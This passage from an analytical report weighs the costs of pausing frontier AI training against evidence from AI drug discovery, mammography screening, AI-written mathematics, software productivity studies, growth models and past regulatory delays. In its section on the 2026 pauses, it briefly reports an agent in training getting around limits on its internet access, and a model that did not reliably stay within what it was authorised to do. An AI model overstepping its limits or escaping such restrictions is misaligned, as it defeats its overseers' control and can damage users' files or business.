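The phase 3 trial should settle both doubts. It aims to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites and give each the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, with neither patients nor doctors knowing which. The main measure is how fast lung capacity declines over the year. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3, "under favorable conditions".

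### How many years AI saves

A conventional drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from target identification to approval, including a median of 8.3 years in clinical development, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. AI has shortened parts of this process for rentosertib.

| Step | Usual length | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a molecule | 4 to 5 years | About 18 months for rentosertib |
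| Phase 1 | Several months | Perhaps more drugs pass; the trial is no shorter |
| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | No clear change |
| Phase 3 | 1 to 4 years | No clear change; 52 weeks of treatment per patient for rentosertib |
| Regulator's review | About six months for zasocitinib | No clear change |

The figures for the first step come from *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. Without AI, discovery takes 4 or 5 years and clinical development takes 8.3, for a total of 12.3 to 13.3 years. With AI, discovery takes 1.5 years and the total falls to 9.8, which saves 2.5 to 3.5 years, or about a fifth to a quarter of the time. If a stronger model could design the drug in an afternoon, it would save at most another year and a half, unless it also shortened the clinical stage.

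Rentosertib entered phase 1 in 2021. If it is approved in 2029 or 2030, as the lead investigator hopes, its clinical development will have taken eight or nine years, which is about the median.

Part of the 8.3 years goes to planning, raising money and recruiting patients between trials. AI could shorten these gaps without lowering the standard of evidence, though patients would still have to take the drug for as long as each trial requires.

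A project that began in January 2027 with tools as good as Insilico's would deliver its drug in late 2036, compared with 2039 or 2040 by conventional means. If the tools arrived a year late and the team waited for them, patients would get the drug in late 2037, a loss of one year rather than the roughly three years that the tools save.

Amodei's forecast requires many more successful projects as well as faster ones. About 7.9 per cent of drugs that enter phase 1 win approval, so each approval needs about 13 candidates. At that rate, ten times as many approvals would mean more than 60,000 drugs in trials at once, compared with 6,147 in Jayatunga's data, and the trials would need proportionally more patients, doctors and money. The alternative is for far fewer drugs to fail in phases 2 and 3. Whether more capable AI can achieve this is the most important unknown in the medical case against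 delay, and four successes out of ten are not enough evidence to tell.

### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

AI can help patients sooner when it improves a service that already exists. In Sweden's MASAI trial, investigators randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI software scored each scan's risk, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

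In results from 2025, radiologists who used the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the standard group, with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same share of false alarms. Finding more cancers helps only if the extra ones would have caused harm, so the investigators also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings. In 2026 they reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This showed that screening with AI was no worse, but the difference was too small to prove it better. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, but it is stronger evidence than any yet available for an AI-discovered drug.

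### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

Mathematical research doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to enroll, so it comes closest to showing what more intelligence can achieve alone. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased frontier model. They fall into 372 "families" of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

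The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and an answer to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

OpenAI translated many of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. It warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A company representative said that about half of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.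 The independent group of mathematicians that advised on the release has not endorsed the findings.

Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters, which can be hard. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of the writer found one of the papers so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

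Even if many of the results fail, the change within a year is striking. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a well-known list. But The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found solutions in existing papers that the keeper of the list had missed. If a one-year pause had begun that month, the 2026 manuscripts would probably have come out about a year later. The loss would be the results that prove correct and that mathematicians would not have found themselves in the meantime.

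Medicine may not move as fast as mathematics. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to find its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more to formalise and verify it. In the rentosertib trial, each patient's treatment alone lasts a year.

### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen group

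The enzyme case is closer to medicine and to the kind of discovery Amodei's forecast relies on. In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first finding from its new biology laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. About 950 agents running on its model Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and selected 20 for closer study. This work would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed that in viruses that infect bacteria, short repeating pieces of DNA sat beside the gene for such an enzyme and the gene for an unknown protein. CRISPR has a similar arrangement. People gave the initial instructions and carried out the laboratory experiments.

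Scientists already knew of the enzyme, a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic says Claude was the first to recognise the larger system around it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Amodei told the UN Security Council that it might become a new way of editing genes, but he called the finding preliminary. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the paper, and a Stanford team had independently described a comparable system.

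Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then questioned whether Claude had made the discovery alone. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, and the new finding matched that work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, Mestre said that his team had studied the system and related molecules for four years without yet publishing its findings, and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the past three. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had drawn partly on his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on what users typed, and that its biologists had no access to such records.

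The public evidence is not enough to tell which account is right. Scientific groups often make the same discovery independently. Even if Anthropic's account is entirely right, the Copenhagen team already had the finding and would presumably have published it, so Claude may have made it public only a little sooner.

### What one discovery says about the next model

A single success shows that a model can do something at least once, but not how often it fails, because companies have good reason to announce their best results. OpenAI's release is more informative than most because it includes the number of problems the company posed. The company reported about one family of results for every eleven problems. This is not a success rate, because one family can contain several results and some of them may be wrong.

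Estimating the benefits lost to a delay also requires knowing what would have happened without the new model. The cleanest test would be to give an older model the same problems, tools and computing power. If it did nearly as well, pausing training would delay few discoveries, because researchers could make them with existing models. If it solved hardly any of the problems, the discoveries depended on the new model. For the enzyme system, one would need to know whether an earlier version of Claude would have noticed the repeats in the same database.

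The value of a discovery also depends on how soon it becomes useful. The search saved an expert weeks or months, but if the system does turn out to edit genes, laboratories will still need years to make it safe, and trials will follow. Amodei cites the 25 years between the discovery of CRISPR and its use in gene editing to show how much time intelligence could save. The same delay also shows that a newly noticed pattern in DNA can be far from a usable treatment.

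### Specialised tools and general models

Almost all the clinical evidence comes from specialised tools. The Swedish software reads mammograms, Insilico's systems choose targets and design molecules, and Nimbus used physics simulations with machine learning. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and won its creators a Nobel Prize, is also specialised, and Amodei himself calls it a narrow tool. A slowdown of general frontier models need not affect any of these.

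Specialised tools can also keep improving during such a slowdown. The blogger Philipp Dubach (2026) reports that a newer system from the drug-design company Isomorphic scored 50 per cent on a hard test of predicting how potential drugs bind to proteins, compared with 23 per cent for AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic was aiming to have its first drugs ready for trials by the end of 2026. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that narrow AI could keep helping medicine without superintelligence. So far, however, these tools have mostly made drug design faster, and nobody has shown that they make drugs more likely to work.

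Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years depends on general models. He wants AI to "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do". The mathematics and enzyme cases are early evidence of that ability, but neither has yet helped a patient. A pause on frontier training would therefore leave the medical benefits with the best evidence mostly intact, and would postpone much larger benefits that are still only forecast.

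The boundary between general and specialised AI is not perfectly sharp. A general model can run specialised programs and select which results to test by experiment, so a better general model could get more out of the same tools. The effect of a slowdown on research therefore depends heavily on which systems it restricts. If a law limited every AI system above a certain amount of computing power, it could restrict a large protein model as well as the next chatbot. A law that covered only general models would exempt the protein model, but biologists would have to wait longer for a better general model to run it.

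## Economic data and growth models

Firms already use AI widely, so economists can measure part of its benefit instead of forecasting it. Most of the good data come from software development, because programmers adopted AI early and leave a dated record of their work.

### Twice as much code at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for checking before it is added to the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, about 2.1 times as many.

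AI did not cause all of that rise. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole company. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, and the second was not statistically significant. Both methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

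The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But conditions at the company were unusually favourable for AI. It put no limit on spending, and its monthly bill per developer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. In older parts of the code, AI raised output by only about 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

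Reviewing all this code became a problem. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received automated review rose to 84 per cent. Developers did not undo merged changes more often than before, but the rate at which they do so is a crude measure of quality.

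### Why the gain shrinks before it reaches customers

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how such gains change at later stages of software development. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. For developers who had adopted every kind of tool, the estimated gains fall steeply from one stage to the next.

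| Stage of production | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

The often-quoted figure of 180 per cent more coding activity refers to commits. Releases rose by 30 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to "weak links". People still have to review the code, test it and decide whether to release it, and faster coding does not speed up those steps. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25, so extra code is a very poor substitute for human work at the later stages.

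A simplified version of their model makes the effect clear. Let X be the amount of code and H the amount of human work on checking and finishing it, both set to 1 at the start and given equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25,

output = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24 per cent, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. But if a developer already has 2.8 times as much code, making the human stage 50 per cent more productive would take output to 80 per cent above its starting level. A new model that only wrote more code would therefore add almost nothing, while one that could do the checking and finishing might add a great deal. The weak-link result implies that past gains were small, but the next gain could still be large.

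More app releases do not necessarily lead to more use. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more mildly on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need more time to find them.

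These marketplaces don't include software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. In it, 32 per cent said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because AI agents let it build its own. Of the respondents who used AI at work, 80 per cent said it had improved their own productivity. But only 37 per cent of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6 per cent called the impact significant and credited AI with at least 5 per cent of those earnings.

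People may overrate their own gains from AI. He and colleagues cite early studies in which programmers liked their AI tools but showed little or no measured improvement. Earnings are also a poor measure of benefit to society. If competitors cut their costs too, a firm may have to pass its savings on to customers, who gain while the firm reports no effect. About a fifth of respondents said that the cost of AI had limited their use of it. McKinsey recommends reorganising companies around AI and sells advice on doing so, which gives it an interest in describing the gap as one that better management can close.

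### Which gains need newer models

If training were paused, firms would lose only the gains that existing models cannot deliver. The two software studies support different conclusions about those gains.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose to 1.5 times its pre-adoption level three months after they adopted AI, and to twice the pre-adoption level after nine months. If they were learning to use their tools better, much of the gain would have come without a new model. But three new versions of Claude also came out during the study. The researchers could not separate the effect of learning from that of the new models, because a made-up release date seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

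Demirer and colleagues offer better evidence that newer tools matter. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, raised commits by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. The timing of the effects also matched major model launches. Autocomplete accounts for about a third of the 30 per cent rise in releases, and the later agents account for the rest. With a freeze at the 2022 level, programmers would therefore have missed most of what they have gained since. However, some of those gains came from software built around the models, which companies could keep improving while training was stopped.

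Companies could make further gains with existing AI models by reorganising work. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer told Eastwood that companies still use workflows designed before AI. He suggested smaller teams and more staff at the end of the process, where work now piles up.

Several executives interviewed for PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* think a slowdown would make little difference to most businesses. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, said most corporate customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with" and will keep adopting AI whether or not newer models arrive. She also thinks the leading developers would profit from slowing down, because training costs billions of dollars and selling their existing models brings in more money ahead of their stock-market listings.

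Mikhailov's claim is about the number of firms, and the economic value may be distributed quite differently among them. PYMNTS also cites an index by the company Ramp in which the top 1 per cent of businesses provide the vast majority of model developers' revenue from companies. If those few customers also produce most of the economic benefit and use the best models, a slowdown could cause a large economic loss even though nearly all firms would barely notice it.

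The argument from slow adoption also has a gap, because adoption would have continued without a slowdown too, and with better models. If the share of organisations using AI at scale kept rising by 6 percentage points a year, as it did between McKinsey's last two surveys (from 38 to 44 per cent), it would reach 62 per cent after three years without any new models. Benefits would therefore keep growing during a slowdown, but more slowly than without one. Continued adoption reduces the loss only if firms adopt existing models faster when they stop waiting for the next one, or if better models would not have helped them anyway. If firms would simply have taken years to adopt the newer models, the loss comes later but is just as large, as with the shifted curves described earlier.

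Ravi Kumar S, chief executive of the technology services company Cognizant, opposes a slowdown in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, published in Time (Kumar, 2026). According to Cognizant's *AI Builder Brief* (2026), he and two colleagues reject a coordinated pause and expect AI's future to be networks of specialised agents under firm controls rather than a single all-powerful system. Kumar says slowing the frontier "won't make us safer". He wants companies to start with tasks where they can measure results, and to build in controls before they expand.

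Kumar's company, Cognizant, earns money by putting AI into other companies. A month later, it assigned more than 25,000 staff to work with OpenAI's products (Cognizant, 2026). It said in the same announcement that a lack of people who can build with frontier models, rather than access to them, now holds many businesses back. Kumar had made a similar point at a company event in New York, where he said the value that firms get from AI is "way below the capability" (The New Indian Express, *AI investment outpacing business outcomes*). Both remarks weaken the economic case against a slowdown. If firms cannot yet use what existing models can do, they lose less by waiting for better ones. Kumar's objection is mainly about safety, though, so he could accept that a slowdown would do little economic harm and still think it useless.

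### What users lost in the pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

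Customers kept the models they had, and new ones soon followed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began rolling out its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, two days later. Either model might have come out earlier without the pause, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

In late September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any running of them with access to tools. Around the same time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

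Users lost whatever GPT-6.1 would have done better than GPT-6, but OpenAI has published no comparison that could be used to estimate that loss. A model that exceeds its instructions can also damage its users' files or business, so not having GPT-6.1 may have spared them some harm.

These episodes are weak evidence that slowing down is free. If a new model would add $10 billion a year to its users' output, delaying it by two weeks costs them nearly $400 million. That loss would be invisible when spread over millions of people, and people can't easily miss a product they have never tried. The pauses confirm that a developer can stop training without taking anything away from its customers.

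The consumers' lawsuit concerns the same loss of future improvements. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the four plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers throughout the United States. They argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, so their argument leaves room for the pauses of August and September.

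The lawsuit does not establish how much consumers would lose. A subscriber still gets the product that was on sale when they signed up and can cancel if it stops being worth the price. The plaintiffs' lawyer also does not dispute that AI could be dangerous. He says it could "kill us all" if private deals between companies control its safety.

Weaker competition could also hurt customers by letting the leading developers charge more for existing models. David Bellamy is a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs. He told the US broadcaster NPR, in an article that WKAR republished, that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He fears that an industry-wide freeze would make that gap permanent and leave the market to whoever is ahead. His institute would gain from catching up. The effect he describes depends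 on which developers a slowdown applies to. If only the leaders slowed to half speed and the institute kept its pace, it would catch up within a year, and competition might increase.

### A small estimate from cheaper tasks

The cost of a multi-year delay depends on how much AI would add to economic growth. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, gives one of the lowest well-known estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He multiplies the share of economic activity that AI makes cheaper by the average saving.

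Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the work done in the US economy. He expects using AI to be profitable within ten years for about 23 per cent of that work, or 4.6 per cent of the total. In experiments with early AI tools, workers saved about 27 per cent of their time. Since labour makes up a little over half of total costs, this reduces total costs by about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent implies that, after ten years, AI would let the economy produce 0.66 per cent more from the same labour and capital. Extra investment would bring the total rise in output to roughly 1 per cent.

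The method behind Acemoglu's calculation is sound for small improvements to existing tasks, but its inputs are old. Demirer and colleagues note that most estimates of AI's effect on productivity come from autocomplete and chatbots, and their own estimates for agents are far larger. If AI became profitable in half of the affected work and saved 30 per cent of its cost, the gain would be 3 per cent. The calculation also largely leaves out faster science, which Amodei considers the main benefit.

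In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel responded to Acemoglu by applying his method with more optimistic inputs drawn from the research. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points of extra growth a year for ten years, about ten times his. They also estimated that AI would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the boost from computers around 2000, and 1.3 if it matched the boost from electricity in the 1920s. The historical comparison avoids guessing which tasks AI will do, but it assumes that AI will resemble technologies that never did research or made decisions.

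### How growth could become explosive

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask whether AI that could replace human workers almost everywhere would raise economic growth about tenfold, to around 30 per cent a year.

In an ordinary economy, investment adds machines but not workers. Each new machine has fewer people to operate it, so it adds less output than the one before. If AI can do the workers' jobs, investment adds workers too. Suppose every $100 of computers, robots and factories produced $80 of goods a year without human help. If the owners reinvested half of that and $10 of equipment wore out, the stock would grow by $30, or 30 per cent. The next year's output would be 30 per cent larger, and so would the amount available to reinvest. AI researchers would also improve the technology, which would speed up growth further.

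Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built a similar cycle into its 2025 GATE model. Spending on computing makes AI better, better AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing.

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs. They conclude that such growth is plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it. The weak-link argument is perhaps the most serious difficulty. If tasks depend on one another, automating only some of them yields a finite gain, even if those tasks become free. Demirer and colleagues note that Aghion and others showed this in 2019, and Charles Jones showed it again in 2026.

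To see how strict this limit is, let s be the share of the economy that AI can do in unlimited amounts at no cost. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rises to

1 / (1 − s)

times its earlier level. If s is 2 per cent, output grows by about 2 per cent. At 50 per cent it doubles, and at 90 per cent it rises tenfold. The really large gains come only when AI can do almost everything. Supporters of the explosive model can accept this, because full automation is exactly what they assume. The elasticity measured in software describes a period when people still did the later steps. It does not say how long they will have to.

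Expert forecasts from 2026 suggest that this stage may be far off. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, is 2047. However, the institute says recent test results suggest that the typical expert underestimates AI progress.

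An AI that met this definition might be unable to lay bricks or repair pipes, so it would not by itself remove the weak links. The date also matters, because at a discount rate of 3 per cent, a loss in 2050 counts for slightly less than half as much as the same loss in 2026.

### The output lost to a three-year delay

Suppose that the economy would grow at its usual rate without AI and that AI adds x to growth every year from the moment it arrives. A delay of d years means d years without that addition. Ordinary growth continues either way, so it drops out of the comparison, and output ends up short by

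shortfall = 1 − e^(−x × d)

A three-year delay leaves output 1.5 per cent below the undelayed path if AI adds 0.5 percentage points to annual growth, about 9 per cent below if it adds 3 points, and 36 per cent below if it adds 15. If the extra growth is permanent, output stays below the undelayed path by the same percentage in every later year.

The result is quite different if AI raises growth for only a limited time. Suppose it does so for ten years, after which growth returns to normal. Output is then on a higher path than it would have been without AI. An economy that gets AI three years later reaches the same path three years later, so the total loss is about three years of the extra output.

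The table compares the two cases over the 50 years after AI would have arrived. It adds up each year's percentage shortfall, so a total of 100 per cent equals one year of output.

| Extra growth from AI | Shortfall once the three-year delay is over | Total loss if the extra growth is permanent | Total loss if it lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points a year | 1.5% | 0.7 years of output | 0.15 years of output |
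| 3 points a year | 9% | 4.2 years of output | 0.9 years of output |
| 15 points a year | 36% | 17.6 years of output | 3.7 years of output |

Economists often debate whether AI will add half a percentage point or a full point to annual growth. Using the higher figure doubles the estimated loss from a delay. Assuming a permanent effect rather than a ten-year one multiplies the estimate by nearly five over 50 years and by almost ten over a century. Raising the growth figure from 0.5 to 3 points multiplies it by about six, which is slightly more than the effect of assuming permanence over 50 years but less than its effect over a century. Over periods longer than about 60 years, a delay costs more if AI adds half a point permanently than if it adds 3 points for a decade.

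Acemoglu estimates a one-off rise in output of about 1 per cent. A three-year delay would then cost 3 per cent of one year's output, or about $0.9 trillion in an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 points a year would raise output by about 7 per cent over the decade, so the same delay would cost about $6 trillion. If the 0.68 points a year continued forever, output would stay 2 per cent lower than without the delay, and the accumulated loss would pass that $6 trillion after about 12 years.

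Whether the effect lasts depends mainly on what AI does for research. Making existing tasks cheaper raises output once. In the growth models many economists use, a single large increase in the number of researchers also raises output once, because new ideas become harder to find as the easier ones run out. Growth stays higher only if the research workforce keeps expanding faster than before. AI could make this possible if each year's extra output paid for more AI researchers and research did not run into weak links of its own, such as clinical trials in medicine.

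An extra 15 percentage points of annual growth cannot continue for long. An economy that grew by 17 per cent a year would be more than 2,000 times as large after 50 years, and would probably run short of energy or materials before then. It would then level off, and a three-year delay would lose three years of output at that high level, assuming the delayed economy reached it too. People on the delayed path would still be far richer than anyone is today, so the lost output might matter much less to them than its size suggests.

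All of these figures are for a delay to the whole economic effect of AI, but a slowdown of frontier training would delay only the part that requires newer models. If AI would add 0.5 percentage points a year to growth and existing models could supply half of that, a three-year delay would leave output 0.75 per cent lower instead of 1.5 per cent. In the explosive case, existing models could supply almost none of the extra growth because they cannot replace workers everywhere, so a delay would leave output lower by nearly the full 36 per cent.

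## What earlier delays of useful technologies cost

Researchers have estimated the losses caused when governments delayed other useful technologies, whereas nobody can yet check a forecast of AI's benefits. Accelerationists often cite an "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting for delayed technologies. AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, attributes the phrase to the economist Alex Tabarrok. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses it to argue against regulating AI as the FDA regulates drugs.

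FDA officials have a reason to approve drugs too slowly. Journalists can name the people killed by a drug the agency approved, but the families of people whom a delayed drug would have saved may never know that it existed. In *The Invisible Graveyard*, Pandolfi recounts that Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the agency, said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug. To know how many people die as a result of delays, we would also need to estimate what would have happened without them.

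### American drugs after 1962

Until 1962, a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it in the United States, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. That year Congress also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over clinical tests. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) gives the best-known estimate of what these changes cost.

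Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall the law had caused, Peltzman built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market and the number already on sale. He fitted it to the years before the law. When extended to the years after, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. A comparison with Britain provides a rough check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

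Losing 25 drugs a year matters only if some of them would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that doctors learn from experience, so sales of useless drugs should drop within a few years. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3 per cent of prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four. He concluded that patients had wasted little money on bad drugs, and that the law cost them a net $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions. He thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect.

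The main weakness of Peltzman's analysis is that it relies on sales, which are a poor test of whether a drug works. Doctors can go on prescribing a useless drug for years if most patients would have recovered anyway. He therefore also used the American Medical Association's evaluations, which cast doubt on 16 of 80 drugs from before the law and 9 of 94 from after it. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the waste from doubtful drugs equalled only about a third of the value of all the new ones. But he left out combinations of existing drugs, which the association criticised much more heavily.

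His model may also overestimate the law's effect. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. He attributed that fall to market conditions and predicted a recovery without the law. If the number would not have recovered, the law did less damage than he estimated. The comparison with Britain makes this less likely, since British companies could draw on the same science.

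Peltzman measured the loss in money, not deaths, so his paper can't be used to estimate how many people died because drugs were delayed. It does show that a rule can cause losses beyond delay. He estimated that the law roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug, and many drugs never reached the market.

Thalidomide is the best example from the same period of a delay that saved people. Pregnant women in Europe took the drug, and it caused severe deformities in their babies. The FDA kept it off the American market, although some doctors received it for experiments. The scandal helped the 1962 law pass, but the FDA had stopped thalidomide under the older law. The case therefore supports testing for safety more than it supports the new requirement to prove that drugs worked. According to the magazine Reason, Peltzman considered safety in a larger study, where he weighed two years of extra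 testing against the prevention of a similar disaster.

### Faster reviews from the 1990s

In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting deadlines. Reviews became faster, which made it possible to study the effects of shortening a delay. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) uses drug sales, review times and withdrawals to compare the benefit of earlier access with the harm from unsafe drugs.

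Philipson and Sun estimated that faster drug reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years and lost at most 56,000. They called the second figure an extreme upper bound because it assumes that faster reviews were to blame for every drug later withdrawn for safety reasons, and that those drugs helped nobody. They converted the first figure from a monetary estimate rather than counting patients who lived longer. The margin is narrower in money, with a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and a safety cost of no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

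The upper bound was probably far too low. Philipson and colleagues estimated deaths from reports that doctors, patients and companies chose to send to the FDA, and most people who suffer side effects never report them. Vioxx alone was enough to change the result. This arthritis drug went on sale in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. The reports suggested about 1,350 deaths. In 2005, Graham and colleagues compared the medical records of patients in California and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks in the United States. About 44 per cent were fatal, which implies 39,000 to 62,000 deaths.

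At about 16 years of life lost per death, Vioxx alone caused the loss of 630,000 to 1 million life-years, at least twice the largest estimate of the gain from faster decisions. An FDA official dismissed Graham's figures as the product of a mathematical model, and the agency might have approved Vioxx under the old timetable too. The case still shows that one rare mistake with a widely used product can cancel years of that gain. A study that covers only a few years may miss such a mistake, or its result may depend almost entirely on one.

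### Golden rice in India

Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Golden rice is genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Scientists made a prototype in 1999, but India had not approved it more than a decade later.

*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) uses a real-option model, which puts a value on being able to wait, to estimate the cost of delaying Golden Rice. A government that fears irreversible harm may gain by waiting until it learns whether the fear is justified. In the model, that information has the same chance of arriving each year. The modeled health benefits grow slowly at first, as farmers take up the seed, then faster, and finally level off.

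Wesseler and Zilberman then inferred from India's decision to wait that its government must have seen costs large enough to make waiting worthwhile, at least $199 million a year for about a decade. They estimated that India lost about 1.4 million life-years over the same period, including years spent with disabilities such as blindness. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* used this estimate to argue that opponents of the rice should answer for the harm.

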